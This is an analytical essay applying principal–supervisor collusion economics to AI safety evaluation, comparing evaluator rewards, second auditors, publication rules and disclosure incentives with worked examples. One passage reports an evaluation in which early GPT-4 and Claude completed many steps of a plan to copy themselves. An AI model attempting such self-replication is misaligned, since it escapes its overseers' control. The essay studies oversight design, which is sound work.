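If the legislature doubles the penalty to 20, the reward has to rise to 15, because each unit added to the penalty adds a unit to the reward needed for an honest report. In 1974, Becker and George Stigler proposed paying enforcers enough to make dishonesty unattractive. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png returned to the question in 1995 for an inspector of a polluting factory.

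The reward can be smaller if side payments lose value in transfer. When each unit the developer spends is worth only 0.8 to the supervisor, a reward of 3 is enough, and at 0.5 no reward is necessary. But an official who personally bears only a fifth of the supervisor's loss needs a reward of 9. That reward also has to go to the official, because a bonus for the agency's budget won't outbid a job offer to one of its staff.

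A reward also changes ordinary play. With a reward of 5, the supervisor is indifferent about inspecting when −1 + 5*q* = −5*q*, so the developer cuts corners only 10% of the time. The table compares this with a supervisor who sells its silence for 7.5 whenever it catches the developer cutting corners. The last column adds the cost of rewards to the harm and ignores any income from fines.

| Arrangement | Inspections | Corners cut | Rounds with harm | Rest of the public's average loss |
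|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest supervisor, no reward | 60% | 20% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Supervisor sells silence | 80% | 13% | 13% | 2.0 |
| Reward of 5 | 60% | 10% | 4% | 0.9 |
| Penalty of 20, reward of 15 | 30% | 5% | 3.5% | 0.75 |

So the reward is worth more than it costs, even compared with an honest supervisor who gets no reward. The paradox of penalties also disappears between the last two rows, because the supervisor's reward rises with the fine.

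But the reward must not be much larger than necessary. With a penalty of 10 and a reward of 7, the developer could cut a corner on purpose and let the supervisor find it. Together they would lose 1 + 10 − 7 = 4, instead of the 5 they lose under a lax deal, and they could share the difference.

### Hiding a finding and agreeing not to look

These rewards prevent a supervisor from hiding what it has found. They do much less to prevent an agreement not to inspect, which Bac and Kucuksenel add to the three-level model. With a reward of 5 and no deal, the supervisor loses 0.5 per round and the developer loses 6. If the developer cuts corners and nobody inspects, they lose a total of 5, so a deal still creates a surplus of 1.5. A larger reward barely helps, since the developer still loses 6 without a deal and the surplus never falls below 1.

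The reward does make such a deal harder to keep. A supervisor that takes the payment and then inspects anyway now gains 9 instead of 4. In the repeated game, patient partners could still sustain the deal, but the lowest discount factor that allows it rises from 0.82 to 0.91, or to 0.95 with a penalty of 20 and a reward of 15.

Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. Otherwise the principal has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and for one without. In their model the evidence concerns productivity, so there is something to find even when everybody behaves well. A safety inspector who deters violations has few to report, and so would rarely receive the higher pay for honest work.

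Another approach is to make the supervisor pay for what it misses. In the running example, suppose the public takes back 5 of the supervisor's pay whenever an undetected cut does harm. The supervisor then loses 10 from such a cut, as much as the developer would pay for silence, so it no longer gains by hiding a finding. Agreeing not to look isn't profitable either, because for that the supervisor would have to bear less than 7 of the harm. In ordinary play, corner-cutting falls to 10%, the same as with a reward of 5.

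The deduction works only if somebody traces the harm back to the missed cut. If the harm is traced half the time, the deduction has to be 10, and if it is traced one time in ten, the deduction has to be 50. Few officials earn enough to lose that much. The deduction would also fall on honest supervisors whose tests failed, so some of them would prefer another job.

### Evidence and judgement

All of this assumes evidence that a supervisor can't invent. Economists call such evidence *hard*, and they call a report *soft* if it rests on the supervisor's word. Reviewing earlier work in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, Angelucci and Russo (2012) conclude that the less anyone can check the evidence, the more room there is for abuse. Anke Kessler found in 2000 that collusion does no damage when reports on an agent's hidden action are fully verifiable. Fahad Khalil, Jacques Lawarrée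 and a co-author found that the principal can't make full use of reports that the supervisor and agent can falsify together but not separately. According to Tirole's 1986 article, the principal can make no use of an entirely soft report.

When a finding is just the supervisor's opinion (a soft report), the supervisor can extort developers as well as collude with them. In the running example with a reward of 5, the supervisor can threaten to report a false finding against a developer that did all its safety work. Carrying out the threat would earn the supervisor 5 and cost the developer 10, so they might settle on a payment of 7.5. A developer that complies and is inspected then loses 13.5 (6 on safety work and 7.5 to the supervisor), while one that cuts corners loses at most 10. The same reward that kept the supervisor honest when findings required hard evidence therefore removes any reason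 to do safety work.

Evaluations of AI systems produce both kinds of evidence. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) draws on a UK government review that distinguishes three types of audit. Governance audits check whether a company followed its procedures, empirical audits measure the effects of a system in use, and technical audits look for ways a system can fail. One of the paper's examples is a technical audit of early versions of GPT-4 and Claude by METR, a non-profit research organisation. The systems failed to carry out a complete plan to copy themselves but managed many of the steps.

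A record of a system completing such a step is fairly hard evidence, since others can try to repeat it. It takes judgement to decide whether the completed steps add up to a danger, and whether testers tried hard enough before they gave up. An evaluation can therefore produce hard evidence that a system is dangerous, but evidence that it is safe will usually be softer. This is a problem because a supervisor that has agreed to be lax with a developer mostly needs to say that it found nothing.

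Angelucci and Russo show that soft reports can be useful if the supervisor starts before the agent acts. In their model, the agent chooses high or low effort, the supervisor may observe it, and everyone sees whether the project succeeds. A supervisor who arrives afterwards can't affect the effort, so she makes whichever report pays her most, regardless of what she saw. If she arrives earlier, and the principal pays both her and the agent for success, she wants the agent to work hard, so she promises in advance not to extort an agent who does. With hard evidence, it makes no difference when she starts.

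This is an argument for having evaluators present during development, not only before release. But the argument depends on a visible result that reflects the effort. A factory's profits may reflect effort within a year, but an AI developer can skip safety work for years before anything goes wrong.

How much the supervisor knows also matters. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) models an agent who knows its own costs and a supervisor who knows them only roughly. The supervisor can't tell how much a deal is worth to the agent, so it loses some of the gains from colluding when it tries to get a good price, and the principal can exploit this. If the supervisor knows the costs exactly, it doesn't face this problem, and its soft (unverifiable) reports become useless to the principal. They are also useless if it knows nothing,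 so an intermediate level of accuracy is best. AI developers usually know far more about their systems than evaluators do, which helps the public here by making collusion harder.

*Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2011) uses the agent's superior knowledge more directly. An agent that proposes a deal may reveal that it has something to hide. Suppose the principal lets the supervisor break the deal and act on what it has learned, and compensates it for any resulting loss. The agent foresees this and never proposes a deal, so the principal never has to pay. A developer that asks a testing institute to skip a particular test would take the same risk if the institute could order a full investigation in response.

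Tirole expects organisations to do the opposite and restrict supervisors with impersonal rules, because a supervisor without discretion has no favours to sell. Discretion works better against deals in which the developer asks the supervisor not to look. The developer usually knows something the supervisor doesn't, and the request may give it away, which is dangerous when the supervisor has discretion. Once the supervisor has found a cut, the developer has no secret left to give away, so a rule that every finding must be made public works better because it leaves less to negotiate.

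Tirole also suggests that the principal fix the total reward and let the supervisor only divide it among several agents, which may suit soft judgements. A supervisor that has to rank ten safety programmes can't be generous to all of them. Tirole points out that it can still favour its friends. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best programme is good enough.

### Second auditors and divided regulators

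A second auditor can check the first. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée modelled this in 1993 with an internal auditor who might collude and an external one who would not. In the running example, suppose that an honest second auditor rechecks a share *s* of clean reports, always finds a hidden cut, and that the first supervisor then loses *L*. The developer pays the full penalty of 10 if the second auditor finds the cut. Hiding it no longer pays if

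*s* ≥ 5/(5 + *L*)

If a supervisor would lose 20 when caught colluding, deterring collusion requires rechecking 20% of clean reports. At 1 per recheck, that costs an average of 0.2 per clean report. If the supervisor would lose only 5, the necessary rate rises to 50%. As before, doubling the developer's penalty makes collusion harder to deter. For a supervisor that would lose 20, it raises the necessary rate from 20% to 43%.

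The second auditor does not need to be especially honest if both see the same evidence. Suppose each would earn a reward *r* for reporting the cut, and only the first feels the harm of 5. To silence both, the developer has to pay *r* + 5 to the first and *r* to the second. The total exceeds 10 once *r* is above 2.5, which is half the reward needed with a single supervisor.

Both arrangements fail if the auditors collude with each other. Two small firms that expect to work for the same few developers could easily agree to do so, and together they are no harder to bribe than one supervisor if only one reward is available for each finding. Tirole mentions that special corps that police the police have the same problem, and gives this as a reason not to regard independent checkers as foolproof. A second auditor who relies on the first one's files will also miss whatever the first left out. If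 the first auditor's tests sometimes fail, the second will expose honest mistakes as well as corruption, so *L* can't be very large unless somebody can tell the two apart.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort proposed in 1999 that two regulators should each see only part of the information about a firm, so that neither knows exactly how much its silence is worth to the firm. Suppose that silence is worth 10 to half of all developers and 4 to the other half, and that the regulator loses nothing by staying silent. A regulator that knows everything can charge each developer what silence is worth to it, and every deal succeeds. A regulator that can't tell the developers apart earns 5 on average by asking for 10, but only 4 by asking for 4. It therefore asks for 10, and half of the deals fail because the other developers won't pay that much.

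Dividing oversight between regulators stops preventing collusion if they share information or negotiate with the firm together. But they often need to share information to oversee the firm well. An agency that sees only a security weakness or only a dangerous ability may find it tolerable, while anyone who saw both would be alarmed. Dividing responsibility could therefore reduce corruption but also cause regulators to miss more dangers.

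Rotating supervisors is cheaper. Tirole cites the mobile corps of French civil servants, outside consultants and anonymous journal reviewers, none of whom deal with the same people long enough to exchange many favours. Rotation does less to stop companies from rewarding supervisors with future jobs, since the company in De Chiara and Schwarz's model keeps its promises to a succession of officials who each stay only briefly. Rotation also wastes expertise, which is scarce in AI.

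### How to pay an AI auditor

A private auditor has to decide whether to invest in good tests as well as whether to report honestly. Bova et al. study this with a model in which 50 auditors check 50 AI companies. Each auditor is either good or poor, and the government cannot tell which. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and earns 1 unit less than a poor one, which never catches any.

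The companies compete in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. An unsafe company works faster but risks a disaster, and if it is caught, it has to slow down, in the main version to half the speed of a safe company. Each company sees how good its auditor is before deciding how safe to be, and can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is good.

In the model, auditors and companies mostly copy more successful peers and very occasionally try something at random, as in biological models of evolution, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Bova et al. then work out how much time the population spends in each pattern of behaviour. They are most interested in cases where society would prefer companies to be safe but companies would not be safe if left alone.

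They compare two ways of paying auditors. Under the first, the government pays an auditor only for catching an unsafe company. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), an earlier version of the study, called this a bounty. Under the second, which they call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table applies their formulas to a payment of 1.2, the figure they use in most of their results.

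| What companies do | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, vigilant | Poor auditor, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, a poor auditor does better in every row. A bounty of 2 would make good auditing profitable as long as companies were unsafe, but the companies would respond by behaving well, leaving good auditors with no violations to catch. Auditors would then stop investing in good tests, and the companies would become unsafe again. In the simulations, auditors stop investing in good tests and the companies that most need watching remain unsafe.

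This seems to contradict the running example, where a reward for findings halved corner-cutting. The difference is in what the developer knows. In the running example, it can't tell whether an inspector will come, so it sometimes cuts corners and sometimes gets caught, and the reward has something to act on. In the model of Bova et al., companies see the auditor's quality first and never cut corners in front of a good one. Bounties should therefore work better when developers can't easily judge how good the tests are. (Keeping them ignorant has its own costs, because a developer that underestimates the tests won't be deterred.)

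A vigilant incentive rewards auditors for deterring unsafe conduct, even though deterrence leaves no findings to count. When companies are safe only under a good auditor, that auditor keeps the payment of 1.2 and a poor one loses it. The payment has to exceed 1, the difference in cost between good and poor auditing. If poor auditors caught half of all unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33, because they would sometimes keep the money by luck.

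Many auditors then invest in good tests, but some do not, because good auditing pays less once companies have become safe out of habit. In that case, shown in the first row, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so auditors grow complacent and unsafe companies eventually return. Combining the two schemes makes matters worse, and putting a fifth of the money into bounties undermines good auditing altogether. The benefits are also weaker with 10 companies than with 50, which is discouraging because few companies build the most advanced systems.

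Bova et al. also worry about slowing down companies when the risks are small. A government regulator with equally good tests reduces risk more than their private auditors do, but it keeps punishing companies even where society would prefer speed, whereas the auditors lose interest. The auditors' advantage matters less when AI does a lot of harm to outsiders. Once that harm reaches about 20% of the benefit of having the technology early, Bova et al. no longer consider overregulation an important concern.

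The scheme depends on the government finding out which unsafe companies the auditors missed, and the model assumes that it does. If the government discovered only half of them, the payment would have to exceed 2, and if it discovered one in ten, 10. A government that could discover nearly all of them would have much less need for auditors.

Bova et al. discuss collusion but leave it out of their model. They accept that companies might reward auditors for approval, and that a large enough prize could outweigh anything the government offers. This might happen easily with their figures, in which the prize for reaching the market first is worth about 100 per period and the auditor's incentive is 1.2 (if the units are comparable). They hope that having many auditors would prevent capture because a company could hardly collude with most of them, but a company needs to win over only the auditor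 that checks it. They also expect companies that choose and pay their own auditors to pay more for a favourable one. If somebody else assigned and paid the auditor, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, the company could at least no longer shop for a lenient one.

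## Does publishing safety evaluation results break a lax deal?

Paying supervisors to be honest costs money and requires someone to run the scheme. Publication is cheaper, because journalists, customers and legislators can then look for signs of a lax deal at their own expense. In the running example, a one-in-five chance of exposure is enough to make the deal unprofitable. But the effect of publication depends largely on what the supervisor has to publish and whom the publicity hurts. Some kinds of publicity increase corner-cutting, and some make a corrupt agreement easier to keep.

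### How likely exposure has to be

The lax deal, in which the developer always cuts corners and the supervisor never inspects, is worth 2 per round to the pair if the alternative is the game without commitment. Suppose that publication exposes the deal with probability *d* in each round, and that exposure costs the two of them 10 in all through fines, dismissals and lost business. The deal stops paying when

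10*d* > 2, so *d* > 0.2

If the supervisor could otherwise commit to an inspection rate, the deal is worth only 1.6, and a 16% chance of exposure is enough to break it. It doesn't matter how the loss of 10 is divided between the two, provided the developer can compensate the supervisor for its share of the risk. That may be difficult if an official risks prison.

A smaller chance of exposure also does some good, because the deal depends on patience. Suppose that exposure costs each side 5 and that they can resume the deal afterwards. The smallest payment the supervisor will accept then rises from 4 to 4 + 5*d*, and the most the developer will pay falls from 6 to 6 − 5*d*. In the repeated game, the deal needs a discount factor of at least

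√((4 + 5*d*)/(6 − 5*d*))

With no risk of exposure, this threshold is 0.82, as before. With a 10% risk, it rises to 0.90, so only very patient partners can keep the deal going.

Publishing evaluation results can expose a lax deal only if outsiders can interpret what they read. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an easy case from May 2024, when Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Anyone could see this was absurd. The story spread from social media to newspapers, and Google adjusted the feature. By contrast, very few people could tell from a table of test scores if an evaluator gave up too early when testing whether a system would help with biological weapons.

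Somebody must also be able and willing to punish the pair. If outsiders recognise laxity in 40% of cases, and a court, legislature or large customer acts in half of those, the chance of punishment is 20% and the deal just breaks even. If the pair loses only 4 from exposure, the chance must exceed 50% to break the deal. If they lose less than 2, publication can't break it. The punishment need not be official. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recall that Vox uncovered contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from disparaging the company, and that the clauses were dropped after the press covered them.

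Hiding a finding is harder to deter than a deal made in advance. Once an inspector has found a cut, the pair gains 5 by staying silent. If they again lose 10 when exposed, the chance of exposure has to be above 50% to deter them.

### Who bears the loss

Publicity also affects supervisors and developers who have no deal. Without commitment, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so when publicity changes one side's payoffs, the other side changes its behaviour.

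Suppose publicity brings the supervisor more blame for each cut corner it misses, so that it loses 10 instead of 5. The developer then cuts corners half as often (10*q* = 1, so *q* = 0.1), and undetected cuts fall from 8% to 4%.

Suppose instead that publicity hurts only a developer that gets caught, perhaps because customers leave, and raises that developer's loss from 10 to 20. This is the paradox of penalties, with bad press in place of a fine. The supervisor inspects half as often (20*p* = 6, so *p* = 0.3), and undetected cuts rise to 14%.

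A published finding can also embarrass the supervisor. A minister may ask why earlier checks missed the problem, or a government that has just praised the developer may not welcome the news. Let each published finding cost the supervisor 2. An inspection now costs it 1 + 2*q* on average, while staying away still costs 5*q*. It is indifferent when

1 + 2*q* = 5*q*, so *q* = 1/3

The supervisor is less willing to inspect, so the developer can cut corners up to one time in three before an inspection is worthwhile. Undetected corner-cutting rises to about 13%. If the embarrassment is worth more than 4, the supervisor never inspects, because it is better off ignoring corner-cutting than finding it, even when the developer is certain to have cut corners.

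| Effect of publicity | Inspections | Corners cut | Undetected cuts | Value of a lax deal to the pair | Value to the pair of hiding a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 8% | 2 | 5 |
| Supervisor loses 10 from a missed cut | 60% | 10% | 4% | none | 0 |
| Caught developer loses 20 | 30% | 20% | 14% | 2 | 15 |
| Each finding costs the supervisor 2 | 60% | 33% | 13% | 2.7 | 7 |
| All three together | 30% | 12.5% | 9% | none | 12 |

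When publicity has all three effects, undetected cuts end up slightly above their starting level. The lax deal disappears because the supervisor now feels 10 of the harm and the pair save only 7 by colluding, but hiding a finding becomes more than twice as valuable. Embarrassment alone makes both kinds of collusion more attractive and raises the chance of exposure needed to break the lax deal from 20% to 27%.

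These side effects mostly disappear if the supervisor can commit to an inspection rate. A developer that loses 20 when caught will comply at any rate above 30%, and the supervisor will find nothing embarrassing at a compliant developer. A government that plans to name and shame developers should therefore fix an inspection rate first. If it can't, it should try to publicize missed cuts too, for instance by publishing after every serious incident who last evaluated the system and what they concluded.

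### Publishing results and publishing effort

A rule that every result must go into a public register stops the supervisor from taking bribes to keep results secret. The rule works best if someone else controls the register, because a supervisor who controls it can hide a finding by not entering it.

The same rule does almost nothing to prevent an agreement not to inspect, because a supervisor that never inspects has no results to hide. An honest supervisor without commitment inspects 60% of the time and finds a cut in a fifth of its inspections, so it publishes a finding in 12% of rounds. Over ten rounds, it has a 28% chance of publishing no findings at all. A corrupt supervisor never publishes one, so ten rounds without findings are only weak evidence of corruption. If the honest supervisor can commit, it finds nothing either, so a lack of findings is no evidence of corruption.

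Inspection records distinguish a lax supervisor from a diligent one much better than evaluation results do. A supervisor that inspects with probability 0.6 in each round has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making no inspections in ten rounds, so anyone who sees a record with none can be fairly sure that something is wrong. The record also helps a supervisor commit to an inspection rate, because developers can compare it with the rate promised.

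Counting inspections is not enough, though, because a corrupt supervisor and developer can stage them. Even if a sham inspection cost as much as a real one, staging it in 60% of rounds would reduce the deal's value by only 0.6, to 1.4. To expose a sham, the supervisor has to publish the scope of each inspection, including which version of the system the testers examined, for how long, with what access, and which planned tests they left out. Outsiders also need expertise to judge the scope, but they may find it easier to notice that the testers had two days and no access to the final version than to reinterpret the scores.

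### How openness can help a corrupt developer

Publishing records of a supervisor's effort could help a developer that pays for laxity, because the developer could check that the supervisor kept the deal. Public voting helps vote buyers in the same way, since they can see whether each seller voted as agreed. Under a secret ballot they can't check, so voters can take the money and vote as they like.

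In the running example the developer already knows whether an inspector came, so a published list of visits gives it no new information. But developers can't see much of what an AI evaluator does. They may not know how hard the testers tried to get round a safeguard, or whether one expert on a panel argued for a harsher verdict.

Suppose a developer has cut corners, and a proper test would catch this half the time. A supervisor that tests properly loses 1 on the test and has a 50% chance of losing another 5 from the harm, for an average loss of 3.5. A supervisor that only pretends to test loses 5, so being lax leaves it 1.5 worse off. A developer that can see the supervisor's effort can therefore buy laxity with a payment of 1.5.

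A developer that sees only the result has to pay for a clean report instead, and a supervisor that tests properly will produce a clean report half the time anyway. The payment *t* must then satisfy

*t* − 5 ≥ *t*/2 − 3.5, so *t* ≥ 3

If the developer can't see the supervisor's effort, it must pay twice as much for laxity. The deal is still worthwhile, because laxity saves the developer an average loss of 5. But suppose the developer pays in favours that are worth only half their cost to the supervisor. It must then spend 3 if it can see the effort and 6 if it can't, so the deal is possible only when it can see the effort.

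Publishing records of effort therefore both helps and hinders collusion, and which effect is stronger depends on who reads them. The developer certainly will, and if nobody else does, publication may help the deal more than it hurts it. One solution is to give the detailed records to a legislature's audit office and publish only totals, after a delay. With so few developers at the frontier, however, each might be able to work out its own share of the totals.

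The closest support for this argument in the economics of transparency is a passing remark in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005). Prat notes that information revealed to a principal may also reach a third party who uses it against the principal, such as a hostile country or a business rival. A developer checking on a supervisor it has bribed would be such a third party. However, Prat doesn't discuss bribery and then makes a different case for secrecy, in which disclosure makes experts less candid.

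### Evaluators who want to look able

In Prat's model, an expert cares only about appearing competent. The public might see the expert's decision, its consequence (whether the decision was right), or both. Seeing the consequence helps, but also seeing the decision can do harm.

Prat's main example is abstract, but it can easily be adapted to an evaluator who must call a system dangerous or safe. In this version, half of all systems are dangerous and half of all evaluators are able. An able evaluator always recognises a dangerous system, but is equally likely to get an impression of danger or safety from a safe one. Other evaluators are equally likely to get either impression from any system. An impression of danger is therefore a sign of ability, since 60% of the evaluators who get one are able, compared with a third of those who get an impression of safety.

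Now suppose the public sees each verdict and eventually learns the truth. If evaluators reported honestly, the public would judge the chance that an evaluator is able as follows.

| Published verdict | System turns out dangerous | System turns out safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Safe" | 0 | 1/2 |

Evaluators never look less skilled for calling a system dangerous than for calling it safe, and sometimes look much more skilled. They would therefore call every system dangerous, regardless of what they had seen, and be right half the time. If the public saw only whether each evaluator had been right, evaluators would look most skilled by reporting honestly, and their verdicts would be right five-eighths of the time. The public would also learn something about which evaluators were skilled, which it can't do when every verdict is the same.

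If ability showed mainly in recognising safe systems, the bias would reverse and evaluators would call everything safe. Both biases arise because one verdict is much better evidence of ability than the other. The problem shrinks when Prat lets able experts do better in the second state as well. In the translated example, evaluators still report honestly when their verdicts are published, provided that able evaluators wrongly suspect at most a quarter of safe systems. Publication then helps the public to judge the evaluators.

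Prat also finds that information about decisions and information about their consequences complement each other. An evaluator is tempted to give the impressive verdict, and only the risk of being proved wrong deters them. Revealing decisions therefore becomes more dangerous the less often the public learns the consequences. Prat cites a survey that found more than 30 countries with open-government codes, all of which allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. Sweden, for example, releases working papers only after it has implemented the decision. The need for visible consequences is a problem for AI safety, where the effects of a wrong verdict may take years to appear or may never be traceable.

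Prat cites a finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watch pension managers closely and question them about strategy. This is only weak evidence, because the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

The model gives a reason to publish evaluators' track records and to be more careful about attaching individual names to new verdicts. It gives little reason to keep a testing institute's effort secret, because hours spent and access granted are not judgements that an evaluator could distort to look clever.

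### Users who watch the regulator

All of this depends on somebody punishing a lax supervisor, and the people who use AI could do that. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations of 100 members each. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. As in the model of Bova et al., members mostly copy their more successful peers.

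A safe system is worth 4 to a user. An unsafe one is worth less, or does harm. The developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system, pays 0.5 to make the system safe, and loses 1.5 if an enforcing regulator finds the system unsafe. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever a user adopts the system, and enforcement costs it 0.5 in one version of the game and 5 in another.

In the basic model, regulators always do better by not enforcing. Their funding depends on adoption, and users can't tell a diligent regulator from a lazy one, so enforcement adds to their costs without raising their funding. Alalawi and colleagues show that this holds no matter how severely developers are punished. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps somewhat, but enforcement tends to lapse once developers are safe, because there is nobody left to catch.

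Alalawi and colleagues then make regulators' reputations public and let users adopt only if the regulator has a good one. A regulator that stops enforcing now loses its funding. If all users behave this way and all developers are safe, the regulator gains 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 by enforcing when enforcement costs 0.5, but loses 1 when it costs 5. In the simulations, likewise, conditional trust can produce full adoption, enforcement and safe development at the low cost, but isn't sufficient at the high cost. It can even reduce adoption at the high cost, because users reject unsafe systems that would still have benefited them somewhat.

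Their payoffs also imply that not every user has to be so careful. When enforcement is cheap and developers are safe, a regulator gains by enforcing if more than one in eight users make adoption depend on its record. One in eight is the break-even point because 4 × 1/8 = 0.5.

Alalawi and colleagues don't allow developers to pay regulators, but their numbers show what such a deal would be worth. With enforcement and safety work, the regulator and the developer each earn 3.5, or 7 in all. If both save their costs and nobody notices, they earn 8. If users notice, both earn nothing. The deal therefore stops paying when

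8(1 − *d*) < 7, so *d* > 1/8

This threshold is lower than in the running example because users who walk away take everything with them.

What these users observe is the regulator's effort, not the results of its tests. Alalawi and colleagues accordingly suggest that evaluators register their planned experiments with the government in advance and later explain how they dealt with unforeseen findings. They also want a register of AI models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system. A preregistered plan would make it harder to drop a test quietly as a favour to the developer. (It would also tell the developer what to prepare for if the developer could read it.)

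The model assumes that reputations are accurate and that unsafe AI harms users themselves, which gives them a reason to care about the regulator. But a company that buys an AI coding assistant may lose nothing if the same system helps somebody else attack a hospital.

### Journalists as informal regulators

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) model where users get their information by adding a fourth population of commentators, such as journalists, who look into either developers or regulators and recommend whether to adopt. A commentator can give up some payoff to investigate, which guarantees a correct recommendation, or guess and be wrong half the time. Correct recommendations improve a commentator's reputation, and wrong ones damage it.

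If users follow the recommendations, a commentator will investigate when the gain and the loss add up to more than twice the cost of investigating. The total must exceed 1 when the cost is 0.5, and 10 when the cost is 5. In the simulations, when the reputational stakes are too low, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that whether developers and regulators behave well depends largely on the cost of investigating, and they recommend more openness from both.

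The effect depends on whom the commentators investigate. When they always report accurately on developers, users avoid unsafe systems and developers make safe ones, but regulators stop enforcing because enforcement would achieve nothing more. When commentators report accurately on regulators, enforcement survives under a wide range of conditions, but not when it costs 5 and even unsafe AI is slightly useful to its users.

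Press reporting on developers resembles publishing evaluation results, while reporting on regulators resembles publishing the regulator's effort. Reporting on developers can make systems safe without the regulator's help, but safety then depends on the press alone. If newspapers later dismissed their investigative reporters, the public would have no working regulator to rely on instead.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles once, after reading a list of payoffs. Commentators investigated when the reputational gain was high enough. Regulators refused to enforce when commentators were watching developers, as the theory predicts, but they also mostly refused when commentators were watching regulators. The researchers count this as a departure from the theory. However, the sample prompt in their paper gives the regulator −1 for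 enforcing even when everybody else cooperates. If the other runs used the same figures, refusing was the sensible choice. A language model's response to a single reading of sixteen possible outcomes is also weak evidence about how a public agency would behave.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues remove the regulator and ask whether the media alone can take its place. Users can always adopt the developer's product, never adopt it, follow a good news source for a fee, or follow a free source that guesses. In the main version, the good source is right 90% of the time and costs 0.1. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. The developer earns 0.4 from each adoption and pays 0.1 to make the product safe.

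If every user followed the good source, a safe developer would make a sale 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. Safety would be worth (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.32 to the developer, so the developer would never gain from safety work that cost more. In the simulations the limit is only about 0.25, because not everyone follows the good source. The fee for good reporting can rise to about 0.35 before cooperation breaks down. Less accurate reporting lowers both limits.

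The media can also fail when costs are low, because people pay for good reporting only when they are unsure whether developers are safe. By the paper's formulas, a user does best to follow the good source only when between about 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Above that range, users save the fee and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then exploit them until good reporting is worth paying for again, so trust and safety rise and fall in cycles. Below the range, users do best to adopt nothing, and developers have no reason to invest in safety.

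Correia da Fonseca and colleagues followed the populations from 1,172,286 starting points, and 38.6% ended with only unsafe products and no users. The average rate of cooperation, which combines adoption by users with safety among developers, was 0.54 out of 1. Small differences at the start can change the outcome. In one version, a population that began with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that began with 45% collapsed.

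In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried something at random, populations escaped from the worst state. A total collapse may therefore be temporary, but the products could do serious damage before it ends.

In this model, news sources are unbiased and each user follows only one. All of the harm falls on the user, as with bad medical advice or a leaked conversation, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say they leave out wider damage to society. In the running example, nearly all of the harm falls on other people, so a well-informed customer may keep buying the product, and a journalist who exposes a lax deal has to persuade voters and legislators rather than customers.

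## Does disclosure make developers test less or hide more?

A developer that must publish its test results still decides which tests to run and how thoroughly to look for problems. If bad results would hurt the developer, it may prefer not to look for them. A duty to disclose can therefore leave the public knowing less than it would without one, unless the developer must also test. However, developers with good results often publish them even when they don't have to, and customers can infer something about the developers that stay silent.

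### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose five developers sell systems with risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer knows its own system's risk and can prove it at no cost, but can't fake the proof. Customers know the five risk levels but not which developer has which. Each developer loses an amount equal to the risk that customers think its system has.

| Who has published | Risk that customers infer from silence | Who now gains by publishing |
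|---|---|---|
| nobody | 3 | developers with risks 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | the developer with risk 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 4.5 | the developer with risk 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 5 | nobody |

Each time the safest of the silent developers publishes its evaluations, the average risk among the rest rises, which gives the next safest a reason to publish too. This continues until customers know every developer's risk, including that of the one that published nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described this *unravelling* in 1981. When it is complete, a duty to disclose adds nothing, and the law only has to punish false claims.

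### Why the process stops early

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that outsiders may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose there are many developers, spread evenly over the five levels, and only half of them have tested their systems. Out of every ten, five are silent because they have no results, and their average risk is 3. Developers with risks of 4 and 5 can hide among them. Customers then infer from silence a risk of

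(5 × 3 + 4 + 5)/7 ≈ 3.4

A developer with a risk of 3 still publishes, but one with a risk of 4 does better by withholding its result. It would publish only if customers knew that more than five in six developers had tested. A public list of the tests each developer has run, even without the results, would show which developers were hiding theirs and restart the unravelling.

Disclosure may also take staff time or reveal a trade secret. If that loss is equivalent to 0.75 points of risk, the developers with risks of 1, 2 and 3 in the original example still publish. The developer with a risk of 4 does not, because publishing would lower its estimated risk by only 0.5, from 4.5 to 4.

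Some readers also don't infer from a developer's silence that its risk is high. If 60% of customers assume that every silent developer has the average risk of 3, developers with risks of 4 and 5 stay silent, and those customers underestimate their risk, which averages 4.5. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) model a single seller in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* and find that disclosure becomes less likely as more consumers are unaware that a product might have bad effects. They also find that the seller discloses more if it can target the information at consumers who already know of the danger, because this doesn't alarm the others. A technical document that only specialists read might let a developer do this.

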